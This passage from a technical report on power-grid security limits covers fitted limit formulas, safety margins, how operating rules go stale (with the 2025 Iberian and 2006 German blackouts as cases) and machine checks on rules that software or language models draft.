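At G = 500, the formula gives 1,200 MW, the same as the fixed rule from the ticket. At G = 350, it gives 1,110 MW, so by the formula the fixed rule allows 90 MW too much. At G = 650, it gives 1,290 MW, so the fixed rule blocks 90 MW that the grid could carry. If plant P loses a generator five minutes after the program fits a new rule, the formula lowers the limit as soon as the measured value of G falls, whereas a single refreshed number would stay the same for another ten minutes.

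Grid companies already use formulas of this kind without any automatic operator. Powerlink publishes its formulas for Queensland in the *2025 Transmission Annual Planning Report*. The limit on the flow from central to southern Queensland starts at 1,015 MW. It rises by 0.1407 MW for every megawatt generated at Gladstone power station and by about 58 MW for each Gladstone generator running on the 275 kV network. The formula has 17 such terms, ten of them for capacitor banks, which support voltage. The market operators of California, Texas and New Zealand also use linear equations for complex limits, according to the Economic Regulation Authority's *Inter-jurisdictional review of limit advice and constraint equation development and assessment*. In its *Limits Advice Guidelines* (2025), AEMO tells network companies to submit equations and does not accept graphs or tables. The companies must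 state their assumptions, and every term must be available as a live measurement.

Powerlink's formula has to work across a wide range of conditions until somebody revises it, which is partly why it is so long. A formula that software replaces after 15 minutes only has to fit conditions close to the current ones, so it can be shorter and still accurate. According to *Confidence Levels, Offsets & Operating Margins* (Blake, 2010), an AEMO policy, when a simulated case lies far from the fitted line, an engineer checks it for data errors, considers adding a curved term, and looks for a variable that the study left out. Finding that variable often means studying more closely how the grid loses stability, which nobody can do for each new formula when software produces 96 a day.

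### Decision trees and their two kinds of mistake

The older alternative is a decision tree, which sorts grid states into secure and insecure through a series of yes-or-no questions. Wehenkel's *Machine-Learning Approaches to Power-System Security Assessment* (1997) explains how to build one. Engineers generate several thousand random grid states and simulate each to see whether it is secure. A program finds the quantity and threshold that best separate the secure states from the insecure, splits the states there, and repeats the search in each group. It stops when a further split would only fit chance patterns in the sample. The finished tree might use ten or twenty of one or two hundred candidate quantities. The engineers then test it on states they didn't use to build it.

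One branch for interface K might read, "If line A is out, G is below 450 MW and the flow across K is above 1,090 MW, the grid is insecure." An operator can follow that easily, but the limit jumps at 450 MW, while the real one rises gradually. A tree with smaller jumps needs more branches. *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding* (2020) avoids this by using questions that combine several quantities. For interface K, the fitted formula becomes the question "Is the flow minus 0.6G above 900 MW?" The method keeps the tree shallow and the number of terms small, so that operators can understand each rule and optimisation software can use it as a constraint.

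A decision tree misses an alarm when it classes an insecure state as secure, and raises a false alarm when it classes a secure state as insecure. Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. A tree that is 98% accurate on 10,000 test states makes 200 mistakes. If 1,000 of those states are insecure and all the mistakes are missed alarms, the tree misses one insecure state in five.

False alarms and missed alarms also differ greatly in cost. Suppose a false alarm makes operators cut the flow by 100 MW for a 12-hour outage, and the replacement power costs an extra $40 per megawatt-hour. That wastes $48,000. A missed alarm costs nothing unless another line fails, but if the chance of that during the outage is 1 in 2,000 and the resulting blackout would cost $500 million, the expected cost is $250,000. On these invented figures, a company should accept about five false alarms to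 avoid one missed alarm. Wehenkel gives a remedy for each kind of error. When a tree misses too many insecure states, engineers can require a larger safety margin before they label a state secure, and then rebuild the tree. This is quick but produces more false alarms. When the tree raises too many false alarms, they should give it more quantities to choose from or more states to learn from, which takes more simulation.

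### How a fitted limit can be wrong

A formula or tree can only be as good as the cases it was learned from, and these may not resemble the grid that operators face. Ramanathan, Tuck and colleagues (2015), several of them from North American grid companies, point out that engineers traditionally calculate limits from well-adjusted cases, in which voltages are good and the voltage-supporting equipment is set so that the grid performs acceptably after a loss. When wind and solar output swings widely, actual conditions can differ significantly from these cases, and a critical loss could then have effects that the engineers' study did not show.

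Random sampling partly helps with this. The Economic Regulation Authority's *Limit advice and constraint equations review 2025* (2025) reports that Western Power, a network company in Western Australia, simulates up to 8,000 cases for one stability limit, with random combinations of the variables. But an engineer still decides which variables to include and how to set up the study, and the regulator found that these choices could depend partly on the engineer's preferences and expertise. If the engineer doesn't vary the number of generators running at plant P, the simulations can't show how that number affects the limit.

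The grid model may also be wrong. Blake's list of approximations includes how demand responds to voltage changes, the characteristics of generators and how their control systems behave. In 1997, Wehenkel thought demand was a particular difficulty, because voltage collapse depends strongly on how it behaves and good models of that were generally missing. Mistakes can also enter through the study data, some of which Western Power's engineers type into spreadsheets by hand. The company relies on several levels of review to catch them.

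Errors in the simulation model are harder to detect than a poor fit. If the model overstates the voltage support from plant P, every simulated limit for interface K might be 60 MW too high. The formula would fit those limits as closely as before, and testing it on held-out simulations would not reveal the error, because they come from the same model. Only measurements from the real grid can reveal it, but like the operating logs, they seldom include the loss that an N-1 limit guards against.

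A formula can give the wrong limit outside the range of cases it was derived from. The simulations for interface K covered values of G from 300 to 700 MW. With plant P shut down, the formula gives 900 MW, but without those generators to support the voltage, the true limit might be 700 MW. At G = 900 MW, it gives 1,440 MW, although generators might fall out of step at 1,350 MW, a type of instability that never set the limit in the cases studied. Powerlink guards against such errors with explicit bounds. Its limit from central to southern Queensland can't exceed 2,100 MW, because above that level transient stability sets the limit instead of voltage stability, and its formula for the Gold Coast restricts one demand ratio to between 4.7 and 6.0. A candidate rule for interface K should likewise state the range studied, G between 300 and 700 MW, as an applicability condition.

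Within the range, the true boundary between safe and unsafe operation may be curved, but the formula is linear. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States developed a method that approximates the boundary with several flat pieces instead of one. This approximation is more accurate, but it gives operators more than one formula to keep to.

A good average fit can hide dangerous errors. In the five cases for interface K, the errors sum to zero and their average size is 18 MW, about 1.5% of the limit. But at G = 400 the formula allows 40 MW more than the simulation found safe. Least squares penalises that overestimate the same as a 40 MW underestimate, which would only waste money. Sun and colleagues judge their rules accurate, but an engineer would still want to know the worst overestimate and the conditions in which it occurs.

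These overestimates matter more once the rule is in use, because grids do not operate at random points. *Sample-Derived Disjunctive Rules for Secure Power System Operation* (2018) points out that minimising cost pushes the grid to the limit set by the rule. A program searching for the cheapest way to run the grid is also likely to favour states where the limit is too generous, since the error makes them look cheap. Cremer, Konstantelos and colleagues (2019) found in *Data-driven power system operation* that even very accurate security rules can create prohibitively high risk when software uses them to choose control actions. A rule that is good enough to warn operators may therefore be too risky to use for setting the flow.

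### Safety margins and one-sided fits

The usual protection is to lower the whole formula, and Blake describes two ways of doing so. An offset lowers it until it is at or below every simulated limit. For interface K the worst overestimate is 40 MW, so the rule becomes 860 + 0.6G. TransGrid, the network company in New South Wales, used this method at the time. Powerlink and several others used a confidence level, which meant subtracting 1.65 times the standard error, a measure of how widely the cases scatter around the line. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of cases then have a true limit above the formula. For interface K the standard error is about 30 MW, so the rule drops by 50 MW to 850 + 0.6G. The confidence level is the stricter method in this five-case example, but over thousands of cases the offset usually would be, because it depends on the worst case alone.

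The 95% applies to the study cases, which engineers choose to cover many conditions, not in proportion to how often those conditions occur. If plant P happens to run near 400 MW on most days when line A is out, the original formula would set the limit too high on most of those days, however well it did across the study. The Economic Regulation Authority's draft cites Blake's policy but treats the figure as keeping the probability of operating above the calculated limit to at most 5%, which is almost exactly the reading Blake warns against.

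Neither reduction covers errors during operation, when generators drift from their instructions and meters misread the flow. Blake's policy subtracts a separate operating margin for these errors. It adds this margin to the confidence reduction instead of combining the two as independent random errors, because the spread of study cases is not a true statistical distribution of real operation. With a 50 MW confidence reduction and a 20 MW operating margin, interface K's limit falls by 70 MW, compared with about 54 MW if the two were combined as independent errors. The policy leaves errors in the grid model out of the margin, on the grounds that engineers generally choose conservative assumptions when building the model. This is reasonable if they do, but they cannot choose an assumption to offset an error they don't suspect.

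A one-sided fit builds the caution into the fitting by finding the line that stays at or below every simulated limit while giving up as little capacity as possible. For the five cases, this line is roughly 813 + 0.717G. It touches the simulated limits at G = 400 and G = 700 and gives up 28 MW per case on average, compared with 40 MW for the offset. Both methods have the weakness that one or two extreme cases determine the rule. If the 1,100 MW at G = 400 came from a typing error, the whole formula is too low, and if somebody mistakenly deletes that case as an outlier, it is too high. An engineer should check those cases individually before anyone relies on the rule.

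This caution costs money whenever the flow would otherwise reach the limit. At $40 per megawatt-hour, the 40 MW offset costs $19,200 over a 12-hour outage, and a company with dozens of interfaces incurs that cost many times. Blake's policy allows a small risk of exceeding a limit because eliminating that risk would be neither feasible nor efficient. The policy is more conservative about stability limits than about overheating because transient instability develops within seconds, leaving operators no time to act.

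A company can also keep margins smaller by simulating the doubtful states. *Probabilistic dynamic security assessment for power system control* combines learned rules with conventional security assessment, which cut computation by 95% in case studies. A control room could trust the learned limit when the flow is far below it and run a full simulation when the flow comes close. The saving would be smallest on a heavily loaded grid, where flows are often close to their limits.

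## How a correct rule becomes stale

A rule can go stale without anyone editing it. The limit for interface K came from a study of a grid with particular lines, power stations and automatic protection, and it holds only while the real grid still resembles the one studied. Most changes that undermine such a limit are routine. They often come from another department, whose staff may not know the rule exists.

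### What changes

| Change | Possible effect on the rule for interface K |
|---|---|
| A new line opens beside the interface | Power has another path, so the flow across K no longer shows the whole transfer between the regions. |
| The company removes a line | The remaining lines carry more after a fault, and the limit is too high. |
| An engineer changes a protection setting | A line disconnects itself at a lower current than the study assumed. |
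| A power station closes | Voltages near K lose support. |
| Solar, wind or batteries connect nearby | Flows swing in ways the study never included, and the formula has no term for them. |
| A data centre opens on the receiving side | Demand rises, voltages sag sooner, and the limit is too high. |
| A regulator narrows the permitted voltage range | The study tested the grid against a range that is no longer legal. |
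| The company renames line A | Software no longer recognises the outage, and the rule never appears. |

Some changes to the grid leave the old limit too low rather than too high. A new transmission line usually lets the grid carry more power, and a company that keeps the old limit loses money every day that it restricts the flow. Nobody investigates the outdated limit because it doesn't cause any failures.

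Renaming a line can be worse than a missing rule, even though it looks harmless. When a company builds a substation halfway along line A, only one half may keep the name. The rule then covers an outage of that half but not the other, although losing either may have the same effect on interface K.

A regulatory change can make many rules stale on the same day. After the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, investigators recommended a common European operating range of 380 to 420 kV for the highest-voltage grid, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). Spain had allowed up to 435 kV. If Spain adopts the narrower range, its engineers will have to repeat any study that accepted voltages above 420 kV, even where no equipment has changed.

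Some mismatches are temporary. If plant P, whose output G appears in the formula for interface K, shuts for a weekend repair, the formula doesn't apply that weekend, because the study covered only values of G from 300 to 700 MW. Operators need an interim limit until the plant restarts on Monday, when the formula applies again. If the plant closes permanently, somebody has to withdraw the rule and commission a new study.

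A company that mistakes the weekend repair for a permanent change discards a good rule. If it treats the closure as temporary, its operators have to improvise every day, and the improvised figure slowly becomes the rule without anyone having studied it. The hard cases lie between these two, such as a mothballed plant that its owner may or may not reopen.

### Plant P closes

Suppose plant P closes permanently on 31 March and line A goes out for maintenance in April. The fixed rule still allows 1,200 MW across interface K, but the formula, 900 + 0.6G, gives that figure only when plant P produces 500 MW, which it no longer can.

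At G = 0 the formula gives 900 MW, which looks like a sensible response to the closure but lies outside the range that engineers studied. If the true limit is 700 MW, the safety margins are too small. The offset version of the formula still gives 860 MW and the one-sided fit about 813 MW, because engineers derived both from the same cases.

When a meter stops reporting, some control-room software keeps the last valid reading. If the last reading from plant P was 500 MW, the formula would keep producing 1,200 MW, the same as the stale fixed rule, so comparing the two would not show that the rule is out of date.

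So neither 1,200 nor 900 MW is supported, and the company has no limit for this outage until somebody studies the grid without plant P. In the meantime, it can either postpone the work on line A or run a quick simulation and set a deliberately low interim limit. It also has to check the remedy, because if generator G2 was at plant P, operators can no longer reduce its output first.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

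Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. People, rather than AI, wrote the rules involved. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate, and the panel published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* notes that the panel's two chairs came from operators the blackout had not affected.

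The rules that matter most here concerned voltage, which depends on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment lowers the voltage by absorbing reactive power and raises it by producing reactive power. Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains that reactive power cannot travel far, so operators have to control it close to where the voltage is wrong.

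Spain had different voltage rules for different plants, according to the grid operator's own account, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025). Operating Procedure 7.4 required gas, coal, nuclear and large hydroelectric plants to regulate voltage continuously at any level of output. Wind, solar, cogeneration and waste plants came under Royal Decree 413/2014 and ran at a fixed power factor, which keeps useful output and reactive power in a constant ratio. For example, if a solar plant absorbs 20 units of reactive power for every 100 MW it produces, a fall in output from 200 to 100 MW cuts its absorption from 40 units to 20. The voltage then rises, and the plant does nothing to correct it.

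Published accounts disagree on how far the law restricted the renewable plants. Industry associations claimed in a statement carried by Strategic Energy that renewables "were not legally allowed" to take part in voltage control. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, stated in a presentation that Spain had required the capability for many years but had not used it. Both could be true if plants had to be built with the equipment but the operating rules gave them no occasion to use it.

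The rule for renewables was probably reasonable once. *2025-April-28*, a page on a blog hosted by the Polytechnic University of Valencia, explains that older Spanish rules treated renewable plants as secondary because they were new and small. Under those rules, it was preferable for the plants to disconnect during an incident, and they did not have to control voltage. Shortly before the blackout, wind and solar were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity. If the rule was based on the plants' small size, that basis no longer held, but nobody had written "while these plants supply a small share" into the rule as an applicability condition. Bialek thinks Spain concentrated on adding renewables and paid less attention to adapting how it ran the grid.

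Half an hour before the collapse, power and voltage began to oscillate across the grid. Operators followed a protocol agreed by the French and Spanish grid companies, reconnecting lines and cutting exports. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) found that this stopped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because the lines were carrying less power. Red Eléctrica adds that the cuts fell mainly on solar plants in the south, because they had made the cheapest offers. As those plants produced less, they also absorbed less reactive power. If the cuts had fallen on plants under Procedure 7.4, those plants would still have had to regulate voltage at the lower output. The protocol still worked as intended, but its side effect on voltage depended on which plants operators turned down.

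The final sequence took less than 90 seconds. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, which also reduced the reactive power they absorbed. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because of high voltage, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, then 928 MW across five provinces. Each loss reduced absorption further and raised the voltage. By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were losing synchronism with the rest of the European grid, and five seconds later they lost their last link to it.

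The panel found no single root cause for the blackout, and several of the causes it did find were breaches of rules rather than stale rules. Some generators had set their protection to disconnect them at lower voltages than the requirements allowed. Some conventional plants failed a requirement to match the requested reactive power at least 75% of the time. Operators also had to switch reactors, the coils that absorb reactive power, by hand, and only about 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32. POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade in the panel's simulations, but this does not show that a different rule for renewables would have been enough.

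Portugal offers a rough comparison. Its renewable plants above 1 MW help control voltage, and no Portuguese plant disconnected before 12:33:18. Bialek gives this as the reason Portugal had no voltage problem of its own. But Portugal also kept its grid below 420 kV, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two rules.

The automatic emergency plans are harder to classify. Both countries had schemes that disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, which normally means that generation is short. The schemes worked as designed, but disconnecting customers also removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage rose further. Later analysis found that blocking the schemes would not have prevented the blackout. The designers had not planned for a collapse driven by high voltage. The schemes were still adequate for a shortage of generation, but the change in the grid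 had made a high-voltage collapse more likely.

Spain revised Procedure 7.4 on 12 June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout, so that renewables could help control voltage, but putting the revision into practice has taken much longer. Acosta (2026), in *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables para dar un empujón*, reported on 30 October 2026 that 15 GW of renewable plants were enabled to help control voltage, out of a possible 32.5 GW. The assumption that every Spanish solar plant runs at a fixed power factor is therefore stale, but it would also be wrong to assume that they all follow the new procedure. The enabled capacity changes month by month and grew by 5 GW in the latest three months.

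### Northern Germany, 4 November 2006

People also wrote the plan that failed in Germany in 2006, and it failed within a day of a change. A shipyard had asked for a 380 kV line between Diele and Conneforde to be switched off, and the outage was planned for 01:00 to 05:00 on 5 November. The *Interim Report* (2006) from UCTE, the association that then coordinated the continental grid, records that the three grid companies directly involved, E.ON Netz, RWE and TenneT, had prepared for the outage.

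On 3 November the shipyard asked to bring the outage forward by three hours. According to Bialek's (2024) lecture slides, which are based on UCTE's findings, E.ON agreed provisionally but did not update the grid congestion forecast it shared with the other companies. It was too late to change the planned power exchanges between countries, and E.ON told RWE and TenneT about the new time only at 19:00 on the evening of the outage.

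At 21:30 E.ON's operators judged from experience, without an N-1 calculation, that the grid would stay secure with the line out. A calculation after the event showed that the grid would not have survived the loss of one more element. RWE ran an N-1 analysis for its own area only and found the loading high but secure. E.ON switched the line off at 21:38, and warnings of high flows arrived within minutes.

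The extra flow mattered on another line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, which joined E.ON's grid to RWE's. The companies had set the protection differently at its two ends, and E.ON's operators didn't know this. A line disconnects when the current reaches the lower of the two settings. Suppose, using invented figures, that one company's device trips at 3,000 amperes and the other's at 2,500. An operator who knows only the first figure and sees 2,400 amperes will think the line can carry 600 more, when it will trip after another 100.

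At 22:07 the load on that line rose again. Many high-voltage lines then disconnected across Europe, and the grid split into three parts with large mismatches between generation and demand, according to a report by ERGEG, the European energy regulators' group.

E.ON's operators needed both the N-1 calculation they had not made and the RWE trip setting they did not know. The calculation would have shown that E.ON had no room for a further loss, and knowing the setting would have told them how near that loss was. An N-1 calculation that used the wrong setting could have falsely reassured them about the Landesbergen–Wehrendorf line.

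The original plan wasn't necessarily bad. The companies had prepared it for the small hours of Sunday morning, and moving it to Saturday evening meant the grid was in a different state. Whether the plan applied depended on the time slot, although the slot may have looked like a scheduling detail. It matters less whether the two protection settings had always differed or somebody had recently changed one, because either way E.ON's judgement depended on a number in another company's records, and nothing alerted its operators to it.

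### Why age is a poor guide

The simplest policy would be to distrust old rules, since a rule is more likely to be stale the older it is. Suppose a change that matters to a given rule happens at random about once every four years. The chance that at least one has happened is about 22% after one year and 71% after five. A five-year-old rule therefore deserves more suspicion than a new one, but on these figures 29% of five-year-old rules would still be unaffected, and a company that withdrew them all would discard many sound limits.

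Rules also become stale faster in some places than in others. A 20-year-old limit may still be correct in a district where nobody has built or closed anything since it was set, while a limit near a cluster of new solar plants may be out of date within a summer.

A single switching action can make a new rule inapplicable. Suppose the automatic operator, the software that refits limits from the live grid, produces a formula for interface K at 10:00 with line A out and line B in service. If line B is switched out at 10:02, the formula no longer applies, though it is only two minutes old. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI points out that analysis tools typically run every five or ten minutes, so rapid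 switching can outpace them. Strictly, a rule in this position is outside its conditions and may hold again when line B returns, so those conditions need checking each time the rule is used. Those who maintain a library of rules should track what each rule depends on instead of its age.

### Dates and versions

A company has to know which version of a rule was in force and when. Each rule should carry a version number, a start date, the version of the grid model it is based on and, once withdrawn, an end date.

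The facts from which software drafts rules can also become stale. A plain knowledge graph might contain the link "plant P supports the voltage at interface K". A time-stamped graph adds the link's start and end dates, so a program drafting a rule in April can leave out a link that ended on 31 March. Without the dates, an outdated link looks as reliable as a current one.

A database needs to store both the date a fact changed and the date the change was entered, so that an investigator can tell what was true and what operators could have known. Suppose an engineer changes a protection setting on 3 March and a colleague enters it in the database on 10 March, leaving the database wrong for a week. If it stores only the date of the change, an investigator will later conclude that operators on 5 March could see the correct setting. If it stores only the date of entry, the investigator will think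 the old setting still applied that day.

Language models make this more pressing because a ticket from 2019 reads much like one from last week, and a model may be unable to detect that plant P has since closed. If 300 old tickets mention 1,200 MW and only one notice records the closure, a program that searches for similar text will mostly find the tickets. The program should therefore filter sources by validity date before passing them to the model, though this works only if someone has entered the closure.

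### Links from rules to equipment

The most useful defence is to attach to each rule a list of everything it depends on. When an engineer records that plant P is closing, a program uses these lists to find every rule that needs review. The dependency is easy to identify for the formula, because G is one of its terms. The fixed 1,200 MW rule doesn't mention plant P, so software that builds the list from the rule's wording will miss its most important dependency.

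The list therefore has to come from the study behind the limit as well as from the text. But the study used a model of the whole grid, so in principle every limit depends on every object in it. If a program flagged every rule after every change, engineers would soon ignore the flags. A workable compromise is to rerun a sample of the study's cases whenever the grid model changes, and to call for a review if the limit moves by more than, say, 20 MW.

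The program has to compare each new model with the one from the last full study. Suppose each new solar plant lowers the true limit by 4 MW. If the program compares each model only with the one before, the difference is never above 4 MW, and 25 plants can lower the limit by 100 MW without triggering a review. Comparing with the last full study would trigger a review at the sixth plant. Spain's rule for renewables also went from reasonable to dangerous gradually, rather than because of any one solar plant.

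A review trigger based on the grid model can't respond to changes in equipment the model doesn't contain. The panel found that Spain's distribution companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, mostly rooftop solar, although many of these were also disconnecting as the voltage rose. Changes can also be missed between companies, as with the protection settings in Germany, so each company has to agree to tell its neighbours when it changes something they rely on.

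Operating experience can reveal some of what the model misses. EPRI found that Spain had persistent high voltages before the blackout, that they repeatedly exceeded limits, and that generators and customers were frequently disconnected. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish power companies, paid for the review and had an interest in emphasizing the grid operator's role in the problem. Still, repeated breaches of a limit are a good reason to re-examine the related rules. A control room could require a review whenever operators override a rule three times in a month, or whenever a measured voltage differs from the predicted one by more than a set amount.

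### Expiry and retesting

An expiry date catches changes that nobody recorded, because the rule lapses unless an engineer reviews and renews it. But if the limit for interface K disappears from the screen when it expires, operators may push more power across the interface than even the stale rule would have allowed. An expired limit should stay visible with a warning while a cautious interim limit applies.

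Short expiry periods also create more review work. With 400 rules, a one-year expiry and four hours per review, renewals take 1,600 hours a year, roughly one engineer's working year. If the company doesn't provide that engineer, people will renew rules by changing the date without reviewing them. Short periods make more sense for rules in fast-changing areas, with longer ones elsewhere, within whatever review intervals the regulator requires.

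Renewing a rule is only meaningful if someone retests it. An engineer can rerun the original study on the current grid model, add cases that have since become common, and compare the new limit with the old. If changes are spread evenly through the year and nothing else catches them, an annual retest leaves a stale rule in use for six months on average. Scheduled retesting therefore works best as a backup to the dependency links.

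Some rules are hard to test in full. In October 2026 Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, warned that the process for restoring supply after a blackout had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). During the 2025 restoration, attempts to restart several regions from their own power stations failed, and operators had to re-energise them from neighbouring areas. Some distribution companies and generators also lost voice communication. A company cannot black out a country to rehearse restoring supply, but it can regularly test whether each designated station starts without outside power and whether the telephones work when the mains fail.

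When a review finds a stale rule, the company should withdraw it but keep it on file, with its end date and the reason for withdrawal. The logs from before plant P closed will still contain hundreds of entries at 1,200 MW, and software that reads them next year could draft the same rule again. A program can then check the new draft against the file and identify it as a rule that was already withdrawn.

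## What can be checked by machine before an operator reviews a rule

A program can test a candidate rule in several ways before an operator reviews it, though a rule can pass most of these checks and still be unsafe. Checking the format takes milliseconds, while a full set of grid simulations can take hours, so it makes sense to run the faster checks first and stop when one fails.

The examples use the fictional grid before plant P closes and the rule from the interface K ticket. That rule limits interface K to 1,200 MW when line A is out and line B is in, with generator G2 reduced first.

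| Check | A draft it would reject | A draft it could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields and units | A limit of "1,200" with no unit | A limit of 1,250 MW copied wrongly from 1,200 |
| Equipment exists | A remedy that uses a capacitor bank the grid doesn't have | A rule for interface J in place of K |
| Source supports the rule | A limit of 1,200 MW that cites a ticket for 900 MW | A limit that the ticket's writer got wrong |
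| No contradiction | A limit above an approved one for the same conditions | A wrong limit on an interface with no other rules |
| Replay on past states | A rule whose condition never occurs | A limit that is unsafe only after a fault that hasn't happened |
| N-1 simulation | A limit at which losing line C pulls voltages too low | A limit that is unsafe only in states nobody simulated |
| Counterexample search | A limit that is safe at G = 600 MW but not at G = 350 MW | A limit that is safe only because the grid model is wrong |

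### Fields, units and equipment

A schema lists the fields every rule must contain and the type, unit and range of values each field accepts. A program can use a schema for interface limits to reject a draft rule that gives the limit in amperes or sets it above the combined rating of the interface's lines.

*Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (Chehade and Zhu, 2026) describes a language model that recommends which further lines to open after a power company has shut some down to avoid starting wildfires. The model may only name lines to open or recommend doing nothing. A program discards any plan that breaks this format, opens a line that is already out, or opens more lines than the scenario allows, usually three. If no plan passes, the program falls back on a safe default such as doing nothing. For operating rules, the equivalent would be to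 keep the current approved rule whenever a draft fails.

A schema can't show whether an empty exception field is correct. Many rules have no exception, so a draft that omits the ticket's "Not valid if B out" looks complete. Developers can reduce this risk by making the drafting software write "none" instead of leaving the field blank. A later check can then compare the claim that there is no exception with the ticket's text.

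A program can also check whether numbers are consistent with each other. Rojas and colleagues gave a language model a textbook problem about three electrical loads. The model correctly gave the useful power as 900 watts and the apparent power as 913.2 volt-amperes. These values imply a reactive power of about 154.7, but the model wrote 100. A program can redo this calculation every time, which few readers would do.

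The equipment check looks up every name in the grid model, so it accepts a draft that names interface J instead of K, because J exists. A program can catch some of these swaps by calculating how much an outage of line A changes the flow across the named interface and flagging the draft if the change is close to zero.

Names may also differ between a company's own databases, typically between the model for live operation and the one for planning. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) used a language model to match the names in two such models, and described the work in *eGridGPT*, a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. The language model took less than a minute to do what normally takes staff several weeks. Choi and colleagues then simulated one event in both models and got very similar results for the flow across a major interface and the frequency at one point. They did not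 report how many matches were wrong, and a line elsewhere could be mismatched even if the results at one interface agree well. A person should confirm any match that a rule depends on.

### Whether the source supports the rule

A program can open the cited version of a ticket and look for the figure given in the rule, such as 1,200. This simple check catches invented citations and miscopied digits. Deciding whether the passage supports the rule is harder and needs a person or a language model.

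Checking only that the citation is right is unlikely to expose conditions lost in extraction, according to Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, a review from China Southern Power Grid's research institute. They recommend examining the original text, the extracted assumptions and the simulated case together.

The program should run this comparison in both directions. It looks for a source for each part of the rule, which exposes an invented step, and then for a place in the rule for each phrase in the ticket. If the draft lost its exception, "Not valid if B out" has no match and the program can send the draft back. A check that starts only from the rule would miss this omission, because every word left in the draft has a source.

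Even a perfect match shows only that the rule follows the ticket, not that the ticket is right.

### Contradictions and the authority of sources

Next the program compares the draft with the approved rules and with the file of withdrawn ones. Two rules contradict each other if, in some grid state, both apply and operators can't obey both. "Reduce G2 first" would contradict an approved rule to keep G2 at full output whenever line A is out.

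A check for logical contradictions alone would accept two different limits for the same interface, because an operator who keeps the flow below 1,110 MW also obeys a limit of 1,200 MW. The program therefore has to look for rules on the same interface with overlapping conditions and flag any difference between their limits.

Someone then has to decide which figure applies. Counting the documents that support each figure is a poor method, because forty tickets may repeat one guess. Meng and colleagues distinguish sources by what each kind can establish. The examples in this table are invented.

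| Source | What it can establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grid code or operating procedure | A boundary that operators must keep | Voltage must not exceed 420 kV. |
| Manufacturer's manual | The conditions for using that equipment | A transformer near K may run at 110% of its rating for 30 minutes. |
| Simulation | A result that holds under its assumptions | The limit is 1,110 MW when G = 350 MW. |
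| Event report | What happened on one occasion | The flow reached 1,180 MW on 3 May. |
| Informal design note | An idea to test | Interface K could probably take 1,300 MW. |

A grid code is binding, but a stricter limit from another source can still apply. If the code caps voltage at 420 kV and a transformer's manual allows 435 kV, operators must keep to 420 kV. If the manual allows only 415 kV, they must keep to that limit at the transformer, because the code doesn't change what the equipment can withstand. A simulation can't override either document, but it can show that a flow of 1,200 MW would breach the code after a fault. Operators then have to set aside the ticket's 1,200 MW figure, provided the simulation's assumptions match the grid.

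Sometimes both figures are right, as with the tickets that gave 1,200 and 1,110 MW for interface K on days when plant P's output differed. Meng and colleagues advise keeping both, each with its conditions, because merging them hides the difference. If nobody recorded the conditions, the program should pass the conflict to an engineer. Operators would normally use the lower limit until the engineer decides, but a lower flow isn't always safer. In Spain in 2025, for example, lightly loaded lines helped raise the voltage.

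### Replay and N-1 simulation

A replay tests the draft rule against past grid states. Control-room software calculates the state of the whole grid every few minutes, and the company can keep these snapshots. A program selects the snapshots with line A out and line B in service and works out what the rule would have required. If the rule never applies, its condition probably contains a wrong name. If it would have forced large cuts on many uneventful days, its limit may be too low, though uneventful days don't prove that the higher flows were safe.

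A rule drafted from last year's tickets will agree with last year's operation, so the program should test it on snapshots from other periods. Those snapshots will still contain few of the further equipment losses that an N-1 limit guards against, so the program has to simulate them.

For each snapshot, the checking program raises the flow across interface K to the rule's limit, because a grid that survives a fault at 1,000 MW may not survive it at 1,200 MW. It then removes each remaining element in turn and recalculates the flows and voltages. The program should combine the snapshot's demand and generation with the current grid model, because the lines may have changed since the snapshot was taken.

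The program can run two kinds of power flow calculation. The DC version is a fast approximation that leaves out voltage differences and reactive power, and the AC version includes them. Chehade and Zhu tested switching plans on a standard test grid with 118 connection points. The untrained language model's plans failed the AC calculation in half of the scenarios. Training on plans from a DC optimisation program cut the failures to less than 10%, but did not eliminate them. The limit on interface K comes from voltage, so a DC check alone would be almost worthless there.

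An AC power flow describes the grid after it has settled. Meng and colleagues point out that it can't establish whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance. Checking stability requires a dynamic simulation, which follows the generators and their controls through the seconds after a fault.

Sometimes the calculation finds no solution. This may mean the voltage would collapse, or it may be due to a data error or a numerical difficulty. The program should record the case as undecided and give it to an engineer. Counting it as a pass could hide a collapse, and discarding it would make the rule look safer than the evidence shows.

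A simulation can also run without errors and still test the wrong thing. In *Large Language Model Powered Automated Modeling and Optimization of Active Distribution Network*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had language models formulate dispatch problems for local grids and write code to solve them. They counted code as passing if it ran, and had human experts score its correctness separately. Their full method scored close to the maximum but still sometimes used a wrong symbol or added or dropped a term.

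If the code for interface K omitted the loss of line C, it would run without error and report no violation. The list of faults should therefore come from the grid model, not from the language model that drafted the rule. The program should also build the test conditions from the ticket and the grid model, because a language model that misread the ticket would set up the simulation with the same mistake.

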